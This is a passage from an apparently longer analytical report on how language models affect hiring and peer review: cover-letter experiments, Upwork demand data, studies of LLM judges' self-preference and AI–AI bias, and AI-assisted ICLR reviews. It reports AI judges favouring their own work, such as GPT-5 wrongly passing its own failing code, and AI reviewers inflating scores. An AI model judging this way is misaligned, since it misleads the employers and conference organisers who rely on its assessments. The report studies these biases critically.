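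Freelancers presumably take more care over jobs that suit them, and they would win more of those jobs anyway, so we can't conclude that three minutes of editing causes a two-thirds increase. If the editing did help, it probably added something other than tailoring, such as a relevant detail from a past project, because tailoring fell as editing time rose in Galdin and Silbert's data. Such a detail would be a new signal of effort, though a weak one if employers can't tell an edited draft from an unedited one.

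### Two experiments with cover letters

Freelancers write a few lines for a job worth perhaps a hundred dollars, and employers can see their reviews, whereas a graduate applying for a first job writes a full-page cover letter and has no reviews to show. Cover letters still matter, at least in the Netherlands, where 80% of companies use them to screen applicants, according to 2024 figures in *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* ("AI makes applying easier, but matching harder"; Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2026).

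*Labor market signals*, which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February 2026, reports two experiments by the same four economists at Tilburg University, Kian Abbas Nejad, Giuseppe Musillo, Till Wicker and Niccolò Zaccaria. For the first, in spring 2024, they recruited 137 students who were about to graduate and looking for work. Each student had an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only half could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, the free version at the time), and they had a short lesson in prompting it. Two recruiters from the company, who didn't know there were two groups, graded each letter and rated how likely they would be to invite the applicant to an interview. The best three letters won cash prizes, and recruiters could ask to meet strong candidates.

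Letters written with ChatGPT got grades 0.22 standard deviations higher, although the result is significant only at the 10% level. The weakest letters improved most. But the students with ChatGPT were not significantly more likely to get a good interview rating. *Labor market signals* explains this by looking at the parts of the letter separately:

| Part of the letter | Effect of ChatGPT on its grade, in standard deviations | Link between its grade and the interview rating |
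|---|---|---|
| Introduction | +0.25* | 0.29 |
| Experience | +0.08 | 0.40 |
| Motivation | +0.15 | 0.82* |
| Closing | +0.28* | 0.47 |
| Layout and clarity | +0.16 | 0.53* |

An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level. ChatGPT clearly improved the opening and the closing, but recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. Students asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section, but it helped them little. As for clarity, ChatGPT cut language errors by 37% but made the text harder to read by using longer words.

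This is a plausible story, but 137 letters can't establish it. The effects on motivation (0.15) and the introduction (0.25) are close, and each has a standard error of about 0.12. The finding on interviews is also very imprecise. The range calculated from the paper's figures runs from ChatGPT lowering the odds of a better interview rating by a quarter to more than doubling them. The experiment therefore found no evidence of an effect on interviews, but it can't rule one out.

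In the experiment, students with ChatGPT made about half as many Google searches while writing. A well-informed letter would therefore be somewhat weaker evidence that the applicant had researched the company, even if the letter was just as good. This is similar to Freelancer.com, where tailoring had mostly been evidence of effort.

In the second experiment, 401 recruiters from the survey site Prolific each graded five of the students' letters. Some recruiters were told nothing about ChatGPT, some were told that it had helped with some of the letters, and some were told exactly which ones. The second group also had to guess which letters ChatGPT had helped with, and they were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance.

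Recruiters who were told which letters ChatGPT had helped with didn't grade those letters lower, but they gave higher grades to good letters that students had written without it. They graded these about 0.25 standard deviations higher than recruiters who knew only that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters, but just 0.09 higher than recruiters who had heard nothing about ChatGPT, which is within the margin of error. So the higher grades may reflect recruiters no longer suspecting that ChatGPT had helped, more than a reward for human writing. The result also rests on only two of the experiment's twelve letters, because only those two were both good and written without ChatGPT.

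To estimate the cost to the economy, the four economists built a model in which the best firms try to hire the best workers but see only their letters. The value of the resulting matches falls most, by 0.8%, when around 80% of applicants use AI. If everyone uses it, the loss disappears, because the model assumes that AI improves weak letters more than strong ones but never changes their order. Employers who know that everyone used AI can then infer the original ranking. A one-click tool that writes the whole letter doesn't seem to preserve the order, judging by Galdin and Silbert's finding on time and tailoring. A more robust result from the model is that hiring is difficult when only some applicants use AI, since employers have to guess who used it as well as who is able.

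### Price and profiles on Upwork

Employers who turn from letters to reputation need reputation to remain informative, but evidence from Upwork, another large freelance site, suggests that it may be losing influence too. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They could not see the letters, but they had each worker's advertised hourly rate and profile. They divided the profiles into workers' descriptions of themselves, their credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio) and their reputation on the site.

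For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang fitted a statistical model that predicts how many contracts each worker gets. They then used the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to calculate how much each kind of information contributed to a prediction. The method adds that information to every possible combination of the other kinds and averages the resulting changes in the prediction. With only two kinds, if a worker's rate raises her predicted demand by 4% on its own and by 2% once the model also includes her reputation, its contribution is 3%.

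Finally, they checked whether these contributions changed more in occupations where language models can do more of the work. They measured each occupation's exposure using earlier estimates of the share of its tasks whose time a model could halve. That share is 2% for photography and 80% for legal translation. The table compares the most exposed occupations with unexposed ones.

| Change relative to unexposed occupations | Since ChatGPT | Year to March 2026 |
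|---|---|---|
| Contracts per worker | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of the profile, all three parts | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Demand gap between workers with strong and weak profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Demand gap between expensive and cheap workers | −3.2%, not significant | −7.9% |

The second row is the weakest evidence in the table, and it doesn't establish that clients stopped caring about profiles. The contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so when demand for translators falls, at least one contribution must fall too. A profile also makes it obvious that someone is a translator. If fewer contracts go to translators, the model will therefore give their profiles a lower contribution, even if clients choose between translators exactly as they did before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total decline is mechanical, and put more emphasis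 on how it divides between profiles and price.

The last two rows are more convincing. Workers with strong profiles used to get many more contracts than workers with weak ones, and this gap narrowed more in exposed occupations. Demand there also shifted towards cheaper workers, although this becomes clear only in the last year of the data. However, the profiles and rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so they may differ from what clients saw in 2022, and anyone who closed their account before the snapshot is missing.

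On Freelancer.com, reputation gained influence and price did not. On Upwork, the contribution of reputation fell by 2.9%, about as much as those of the other two parts of the profile. The mechanical problem could explain some of that difference, and so could the dates, since Cui and colleagues' data end in September 2023. The two studies may also have picked up different effects of AI. Letters become less informative when weak workers can write them as well as strong ones, while degrees and good reviews become less important when weak workers can also do the job as well. Siddiq and Zhang favour the second explanation, which they call commoditisation, because language models would not have made a degree easier to fake.

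Whether hiring got worse depends largely on why a better translator loses a contract to a cheaper one. A client who can't tell which translator is better, and so picks the cheaper one, may end up with a bad translation. But if both translators would produce much the same text with AI, picking the cheaper one is sensible.

### Why the totals could stay the same

Cui and colleagues suggest that hiring held steady because employers switched to judging applicants by reputation, which is probably part of the answer. An employer with fifty bids for a small job can nearly always find someone acceptable with good reviews, even if the letters have become less useful. But reputation is a poor guide to ability by Galdin and Silbert's estimate, so an employer who relies on it will often fill the job without hiring the best person, particularly if that person is new to the site.

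That kind of loss is hard to see in totals. Suppose employers give 600 of 1,000 jobs to able workers, who finish 95% of their jobs, and 400 to weak workers, who finish 90%. Together they complete 930 jobs. If cover letters no longer help employers tell the two groups apart, and the jobs are split evenly, employers still fill all 1,000 and workers complete 925. A hundred jobs have gone from able workers to weak ones, but the completion rate has fallen by only half a percentage point, too little to notice on a graph of weekly figures.

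AI can also waste job seekers' time without changing the number of matches. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) describes an experiment that offered AI writing help to employers rather than applicants. Employers who could start from an AI-written draft were 19% more likely to post a job, but no more matches resulted. Job seekers spent time applying to the extra posts, which came from employers who were less serious about hiring.

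Another reason for caution is that Cui and colleagues observed only the first five months, when the tool wrote about a sixth of the letters. Employers could discount letters straight away, but it takes longer for good workers to give up on the site, or for weak ones to find that they now have a chance. On Upwork, the changes were largest at the end of the period, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Freelancer.com also limits how many bids a worker can send each month, which most job markets don't, so employers there may have avoided some of the extra applications that AI brought elsewhere.

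To settle the question, researchers would need a measure of the hired workers' ability that AI could not have affected. For established freelancers, the sites already have ratings from before ChatGPT. If the workers who won jobs in 2024 had worse ratings in 2022 than the workers who won similar jobs in 2022, the simulation was broadly right. If their old ratings were just as good, employers had found other ways to choose. Newcomers have no old ratings, so a site would have to give them a supervised test. Researchers would also need to assess the finished work, because AI may have made ability less important. To isolate the effect of the letters, a site would have to switch its writing tool on for randomly chosen groups of jobs rather than randomly chosen workers, because once employers distrust some letters, they distrust everyone's.

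One study did follow applicants beyond the hiring decision: the experiment with résumé help that Shahidi and colleagues cite. Wiles's *Artificial Intelligence in Labor Market Matching* reports that it also found no harm to employers or to the quality of matches. But the experiment dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the tool only improved what workers had written themselves.

Nearly all of this evidence also concerns human employers. To check whether their recruiters had secretly used a model, the Tilburg economists had ChatGPT grade the same letters. ChatGPT consistently gave higher grades to the letters it had helped write, and the recruiters' grades differed enough from ChatGPT's to suggest that they had read the letters themselves. Nobody knows how the Upwork clients chose. Human readers may become less typical as more employers screen with AI.

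Human employers on Freelancer.com started discounting tailored letters after about a month. An employer who leaves the scoring to a model may not notice any change, and the models that Pagan and colleagues tested still rewarded the crudest kind of tailoring.

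## Does the preference for AI text survive when quality is held equal?

When a model picks an AI-written summary over a human one, it may be choosing the better text. The experiments with product descriptions and résumés tried to account for this with human readers and statistical adjustments, but neither method can establish that two texts are equally good. Other researchers use tasks with an answer key, such as mathematics and programming, where anyone can check whether the judging model chose a wrong answer. Most of these tests measure self-preference by comparing a model's own output only with the output of other models.

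### Bias, quality and measurement error

Suppose a model and a rival answer the same 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right on each. The model is right on 60 and the rival on 40. The model then judges which answer to each question is better. It picks its own 73 times, which looks like favouritism.

However, 55 of those votes were correct judgements of quality, because the judge's own answer was right. The other 18 were votes for its own wrong answers. These may not all reflect bias, because the judge had already got those questions wrong, so it probably finds them hard and may be guessing. To check, we can replace each of its wrong answers with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again. If the judge still votes for the wrong answer 16 of the 18 times, most of its mistakes had nothing to do with who wrote the answer.

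| Votes for its own answer | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer was right | 55 | Correct judgement of quality |
| Its answer was wrong, but it backs other models' wrong answers just as often | 16 | Artefact of testing the judge on questions it can't do |
| Its answer was wrong, and it backs other models' wrong answers less often | 2 | Bias |

### Replacing the judge's own answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applies this test to four well-known studies of self-preference, using 16 models, nine sets of tasks and 37,448 comparisons. The procedure has four steps.

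1. Take the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway.
3. Find other models' answers that were also worse than the reference, and have the judge compare each of them with it.
4. Subtract the average probability in step 3 from the probability in step 2, and test whether the difference is above zero across all the questions.

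If a judge gives its own wrong answers a 40% chance and other models' wrong answers a 35% chance, its self-preference is 5 percentage points, whereas the earlier studies would have reported 40%.

On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. Half the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The 89.6% is slightly too high, because it appears to be a simple average that counts judges biased against their own answers as more than 100% explained. Counting them as 100% gives about 85%. Excluding two sets of news summaries, judges gave their own inferior answers an average probability of about 39%, only about 5 points more than they gave other models' inferior answers. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior work about 20 points less than other models'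 inferior work.

The remaining bias was concentrated in larger models. The table shows it for the Qwen 2.5 models, with sizes given in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and AlpacaEval is a collection of everyday requests.

| Size of judge | Remaining bias on MMLU (points) | Remaining bias on AlpacaEval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2.8 | −2.3 |
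| 7 billion | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 12.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 17.1 | 11.9 |
| 72 billion | 19.3 | Not tested |

This pattern is a reason not to dismiss self-preference, since employers are more likely to use large models than small ones. But large models get few questions wrong, so there is little evidence about them. The 19.3-point figure for the largest Qwen model is based on just 50 questions.

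Consistency could also explain some of the remaining preference. A judge that has calculated 7 × 8 as 54 will choose "54", whoever wrote it, over a different wrong answer, such as the 58 another model might give. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's. The results were less precise but similar, so consistency is probably not the whole explanation.

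The control makes the study less useful for understanding job applications. The substitute answers also came from models, so any general preference a judge has for AI writing cancels out in step 4. The study therefore shows that much of the apparent self-preference was an artefact, but it can't show whether AI–AI bias was one too.

### Grading one answer at a time

Pombal and colleagues found a more persistent effect when judges checked answers against a rubric. On programming problems, the judge had to say whether code would pass a particular test, and the researchers could check its answer by running the code. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models.

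Skill could explain some of this, because a strong programmer's mistakes are subtle and any judge would find them harder to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared only pieces of code that the twelve judges as a group had found similarly hard to assess. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, and it fell to zero only in the easiest, where its own code rarely failed. The researchers also paired GPT-5 with one comparably strong rival at a time and used only tests that both had failed. The ratio was then between 5 and 12, depending on the rival.

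These ratios can't be compared directly with the 5 points left over in the matched-control study, because a ratio can be large even when errors are rare. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly, so a large ratio there can still mean few errors. On the medical answers, GPT-5 wrongly gave itself credit on 8.3% of the criteria it had failed, against 5.4% for unrelated models, which is a ratio of about 1.5 but a gap of only 3 points. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 only with models of similar quality, its ratio fell to 1.38. The ratios for most other judges ended up close to 1.

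The effect was stronger on code that judges recognised as their own, which fits the idea that recognition causes the bias. But the researchers asked each judge whether it had written the code, and a judge may be more inclined to say yes to code that looks right to it. The same pattern could also arise if a model misreads a problem when writing a program and misreads it again when checking the program. It may then pass the code without any preference for its own work.

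Having the judge reason before answering does not seem to help. In Pombal and colleagues' test of instruction-following, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no self-preference at its default setting, but a self-preference ratio of about 1.6 when it reasoned first. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias for some models and increased it for others.

### Some models mark themselves down

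Judges differ widely, which averages can obscure. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers written by 20 other models, and kept pairs whose scores were within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with similarly scored answers from other models, and also judged pairs in which neither answer was its own. The researchers counted a choice only if the judge made the same one when the order of the answers was reversed.

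LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time and any given answer by another model 43% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, choosing its own answers 19% of the time and others' 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others', and three showed no clear preference. An applicant who correctly guessed the employer's model and used it to write her letter could therefore end up worse off.

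Yang and colleagues also had the most biased judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Favouring relatives

A judge may also favour models that resemble it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge saw answers from a smaller or larger model in its own family and from models in other families, but never its own answers.

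The study shows how easily quality can pass for bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support and the other families' answers 46%, so it looks heavily biased. The Yi judge gave every family about 50% on average and looks fair. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The right comparison is between judges looking at the same family's answers:

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference (points) |
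|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

So Yi's judge was about as biased as Qwen's, but the weakness of Yi's answers had concealed the bias. The family effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for the preferences of two human readers, although those readers often disagreed. It shrank by 61% when the researchers adjusted for how predictable each answer was to the judge. That supports familiarity as an explanation for the family effect in these models, even though familiarity explained little of the self-preference on code.

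Familiarity could also lead models to favour AI writing over human writing, but this study contained no human writing, so it can't test that.

### Changing the judge from the inside

If self-preference has a recognisable form inside a model, it might be possible to remove it there. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that determine what it writes next. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a pattern in the activations that accompanies unjustified votes for the model's own work. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5, and three other models judged which summary was better.

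In the simpler of their two methods, they averaged the activations from biased votes and from unbiased votes and took the difference, which is called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's activations while it judges should push it towards unbiased votes. In the other method, a program adjusted the vector step by step until it made the desired vote more likely. They compared both with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good votes.

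| Method | Unjustified votes for itself that changed | Justified votes for itself that changed | Correct votes for the rival that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The 97% in the first column is impressive only until one reads the rest of the row. A judge that always voted against itself would correct 100% of its unjustified votes, and steering by averages comes close to producing such a judge. Suppose there are 100 votes of each kind. Steering by averages fixes 97 mistakes and creates 110, steering by optimisation fixes 97 and creates 97, and fine-tuning fixes 49 and creates 19. By this count only fine-tuning improves the judge, although Barzdukas and colleagues present steering as the more effective remedy for the bias itself. (A simple reminder about self-preference in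 the instructions corrected none of the unjustified votes.)

The method may also be correcting the wrong problem. The matched-control study, which five of the same researchers later worked on, implies that many votes of the kind they were correcting were uncertain guesses, not favouritism. Employers also can't usually steer a commercial model this way, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers access to their models' activations.

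### Writing with no answer key

Researchers can't test a cover letter by running it, as they can with code, so studies of writing need another way to hold quality equal. One option is to keep the text the same and change only what the judge knows about its author.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, prefer their own work when quality is held equal. To remove differences in style, they had each model choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and then had all ten rate the selections from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points above the others and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 above, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 below. But the judges largely agreed about which models chose well. After adjustments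 for this and for each judge's strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points across all ten judges, and practically zero without the two that gave nearly everything the same marks.

Labels had a larger effect. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the instructions called it "your own selection" than when they attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, which are closer to an application essay. The label raised the overall mark by 0.2 points out of ten, and the true author made no detectable difference. However, a separate model had first rewritten all the proposals in a uniform style, so the test could not detect an advantage from style.

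Employers don't normally tell a model who wrote a letter, but an applicant might do so accidentally through the filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon mark four texts he had written himself, changing only the filename to suggest a human author, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The labels typically moved the mark by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten, and the three models did not consistently prefer their own names. The effects on single texts were much larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an exam answer 0.75 points more with Claude's name on it than with a rival's, but gave a book extract 0.56 points less. Popov did find some self-preference in a second experiment, where models had written the texts.

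On writing, as on mathematics, there is little sign that AI judges consistently favour their own work once researchers control for quality. These models are also among the most recent tested. This is further evidence that applicants don't need to use the same model as the employer, but it doesn't show that they can do without a model altogether. GPT-4o still chose AI-polished résumé summaries about three times out of four, and the studies above can't explain that result because they compare models with each other or change only the label.

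A panel of models can't provide the standard of quality either. If every model overrates AI prose by one point, the panel will too, and it will rate a mediocre AI letter and a good human one as equal.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories by people with 100 by five language models. Human readers and a language model rated the stories on eleven qualities without being told who had written them. The human readers rated the two sets of stories about equally on nine qualities and preferred the AI stories on authenticity and elaboration. The model rated the AI stories higher on all eleven.

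The size of the gap is more informative than the count. Averaged over the eleven qualities, human readers rated the AI stories about 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, and the model rated them about 0.40 points higher. On creativity, the two gaps were almost identical, at 0.11 and 0.10. The model's gap was statistically significant because the model gave nearly every story close to full marks, which also left no room on the scale for a larger gap. Tutone and colleagues call the result self-preference, but five models wrote the stories, so it is better evidence of a general preference for AI writing.

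This test is the closest of these to an admissions essay, and it suggests that AI–AI bias survives when human readers find the texts about equally good. But it used only one judge, and the human stories came from an online writing forum, where the writers were not competing for university places.

Human taste in letters is also an imperfect standard, because employers are trying to find good workers. How well an applicant does the job is a more direct measure, though it comes later and exists only for people who were hired. Freelancer.com's records include letters from workers whose clients later rated them. If workers with AI-written letters and workers with human-written ones earned the same ratings on similar jobs, a model that consistently ranked the AI-written letters higher would be misjudging the applicants, even if those letters were better written. This comparison would measure the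 error that can keep people from being hired.

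## Do AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers?

At the big machine learning conferences, authors use language models to write papers, reviewers use them to write reviews, and anyone can read both online. Researchers submit a paper anonymously, and the conference asks three or four others in the field to comment on it and score it. The authors reply to the comments, and reviewers can then change their scores. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, then writes a metareview that weighs the reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

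Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, used these records to check whether AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers. They collected more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. ICLR provides the best evidence because it publishes the papers it rejects, while the other two publish few of theirs.

The records don't show who used AI, so Sharma and colleagues estimated it from vocabulary. They treated each text as a mixture of human and AI writing,

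(1 − α) × P + α × Q,

where P describes how often each word appears in human text, Q describes how often it appears in text by models, and α is the AI share. They found the α that made the actual text most probable, and counted the text as AI-assisted if α was above 15%. The method can't distinguish a reviewer who asked a model for its opinion from one who asked it to fix her grammar.

### An apparent preference

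The table shows the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10. "Human" means the method found little or no AI text.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Both kinds of reviewer scored AI-assisted papers lower. AI-assisted reviewers gave higher scores than other reviewers to both kinds of paper, but the difference was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers, which looks like favouritism.

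Some research areas might use more AI than others and also give higher or lower scores. To adjust for this, Sharma and colleagues fitted the equation

rating = β₀ + β₁ × paper + β₂ × review + β₃ × paper × review + area + error,

where "paper" and "review" are each 1 if AI-assisted and 0 if not. The product of the two is called an interaction term. It equals 1 only when both sides used AI, so β₃ measures any extra kindness on top of AI-assisted reviewers' general generosity.

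The estimates were β₀ = 5.145, β₁ = −0.962, β₂ = 0.253 and β₃ = 0.376. In the baseline area, an AI-assisted paper with an AI-assisted review would score 5.145 − 0.962 + 0.253 + 0.376 = 4.81 on average, and 4.44 without β₃, the extra score when both are AI-assisted. With its margin of error, β₃ ranges from 0.22 to 0.53, so chance is unlikely to explain the effect. However, both the paper and the review were AI-assisted in only 685 of the 74,414 ICLR pairs, and those papers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

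### Papers of similar quality

Sharma and colleagues next compared scores within the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and one human review. AI-assisted reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.340 points higher than human reviewers did, and human papers 0.244 points higher. Their extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers was therefore 0.096 points, down from the original 0.376 and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Most of the original figure had come from comparing different papers.

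Even the remaining 0.096 may have nothing to do with AI writing, because AI-assisted reviewers are more lenient towards weak papers in general. Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a measure of its quality. When that review's score was 3 or less, the AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human ones. The gap was smaller for better papers and disappeared for the best.

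AI-assisted papers gain more from this leniency because a larger share of them are weak. According to the study's counts, 52% of them were in the lowest group, compared with 28% of human papers. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add 0.45 points to every paper in that group and nothing to any other. The average AI-assisted paper then gains 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23 points and the average human paper 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.13. The difference is about 0.1 points, as in the real data, even though the reviewers in this example ignore whether a paper was AI-assisted.

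If that explanation is right, the extra kindness should disappear among papers of similar quality:

| Score from the set-aside reviewer | Number of AI-assisted papers | Extra kindness to AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 173 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 66 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 65 | −0.09 |
| 8 or more | 29 | +0.37 |

None of these figures is statistically different from zero, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that the favouritism was an illusion.

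I would put it slightly less strongly, since groups of 29 to 173 papers are too small to rule out a modest bias.

One reviewer's score is also a rough guide to quality. When Sharma and colleagues ran the regression separately within each group, the extra kindness among middling papers was still about 0.5 points and statistically significant. At NeurIPS 2025 it was 0.18 on a six-point scale, also significant. But these regressions have the same weakness as the first one, because they compare different papers. Among accepted ICLR papers the figure was 0.13 and not significant, but this is a weak test because reviewers' scores help determine which papers are accepted.

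Any favouritism in peer review is much weaker than the AI–AI bias in laboratory experiments, where models chose between two short texts. A reviewer scores one long paper at a time and can overrule the model.

### When a model writes the whole review

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025 to see how a model scores papers on its own. GPT-4o scored human-written papers 1.62 points higher than human reviewers had, and AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher. The 0.63-point difference again looks like favouritism.

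GPT-4o gave almost every paper between 6 and 7. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without opening it would appear to favour AI-assisted papers by much the same amount. If people had given AI-assisted papers 4.25 on average and human papers 4.88, that reviewer's scores would be 2.25 points higher than people's for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 points higher for human papers. In samples made up wholly or mostly of accepted papers, where people scored the two groups similarly, GPT-4o's extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers disappeared at all three conferences.

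This score compression is a bigger problem than favouritism would be. On ICLR's scale, a 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and a 6 is just above it. If a model gives every paper a 6 or 7, every score is a recommendation to accept, and the area chair learns almost nothing from it.

Newer models are also too generous. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, gave GPT-5-mini an example paper for each possible score, choosing papers whose human reviewers had all agreed on that score. Across 1,441 papers, the model still overrated those that people had scored low, though it was closer to human scores on strong papers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI systems review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers.

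If a model raises every paper's score by the same amount, its generosity does no harm because the ranking stays the same. But the AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate a correlation of about 0.20 between two human reviews of the same ICLR paper, and a sample of 60 papers is too small to distinguish the two figures.

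The AI reviewers agreed with each other much more than the human reviewers did, with a correlation of 0.49. A conference asks for several reviews partly so that one reviewer's mistakes don't decide the outcome, and this works less well if the reviewers make the same mistakes. The AI reviewers also reused phrases more often. Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after an AI had rewritten them.

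### Final recommendations

Lenient reviews do less damage if area chairs discount them. Sharma and colleagues counted a review as agreeing with ICLR's final decision if it gave an accepted paper more than 5 or a rejected paper 5 or less. By this measure, 77.7% of human reviews and 73.8% of AI-assisted reviews agreed. Among papers that the set-aside reviewer gave a 5, about 92% of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision scored a rejected paper above 5.

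Area chairs use AI too, and about 49% of metareviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted. Among papers with similar scores in the same research area, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the metareview was AI-assisted. A paper with an even chance would have a 55% chance instead. (The published margin of error looks far too narrow for at most 19,000 papers, but the effect would probably survive a wider one.)

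The area chairs don't seem to have got this leniency from the model. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide which to accept, it accepted only 44. The area chairs had accepted 107, including all 44. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use AI mainly for acceptances, which require little more than a summary of the reviews, and write the harder rejections themselves.

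### The scan of ICLR 2026

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, November 2025) reports the results of running an AI detector on all the papers and reviews at ICLR 2026. The detector classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Papers were more often human work, with 61% classed as mostly human-written and 9% as more than half AI text.

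Pangram sells the detector, so it has a commercial interest in both the problem and the tool's accuracy. When Pangram tested the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the detector classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

Papers with more AI text received lower scores. This is compatible with the laboratory finding that models prefer AI writing, although Emi presents the two as opposites. The scores come from all reviewers, including humans, and papers with a lot of AI text may be worse. In the ICLR data from earlier years, AI-assisted papers scored lowest even though AI-assisted reviewers were unusually generous to them.

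The more AI-generated text a review contained, the higher its score tended to be. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports average scores of 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones. Emi infers that reviewers are delegating their judgement to AI as well as the writing. This is plausible, though reviewers who delegate may also be more lenient to begin with.

Scores from AI-generated reviews still predicted ICLR's decisions, but less well than scores from human reviews. Baumann and colleagues compared the two on 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. Given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the average human score ranked the accepted one higher 82% of the time and the average AI score did so 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison somewhat favours the human scores, because most reviews at the conference were not fully AI-generated, so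 the human average usually combines more reviews.

Emi also cites the economist Alex Imas's argument that AI-generated reviews will crowd out human ones because they take less effort to produce, while checking a review's quality takes as much work as reviewing the paper. This is the same problem as with cover letters, except that the reviewer is now the sender and the area chair is the receiver.

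ICLR responded that it would reject papers without further review if their authors had not disclosed extensive use of language models. Reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. The organisers would use detectors only to choose which papers and reviews to check, and would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence.

### Trials at three conferences

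The evidence from ICLR's records doesn't show whether AI makes reviewers more lenient or lenient reviewers use more AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that could in principle separate the two. Among papers whose authors allowed AI use, the researchers randomly chose 1,686 for review under a complete ban. The other 15,191 could go to reviewers who were allowed to use AI to understand the paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper.

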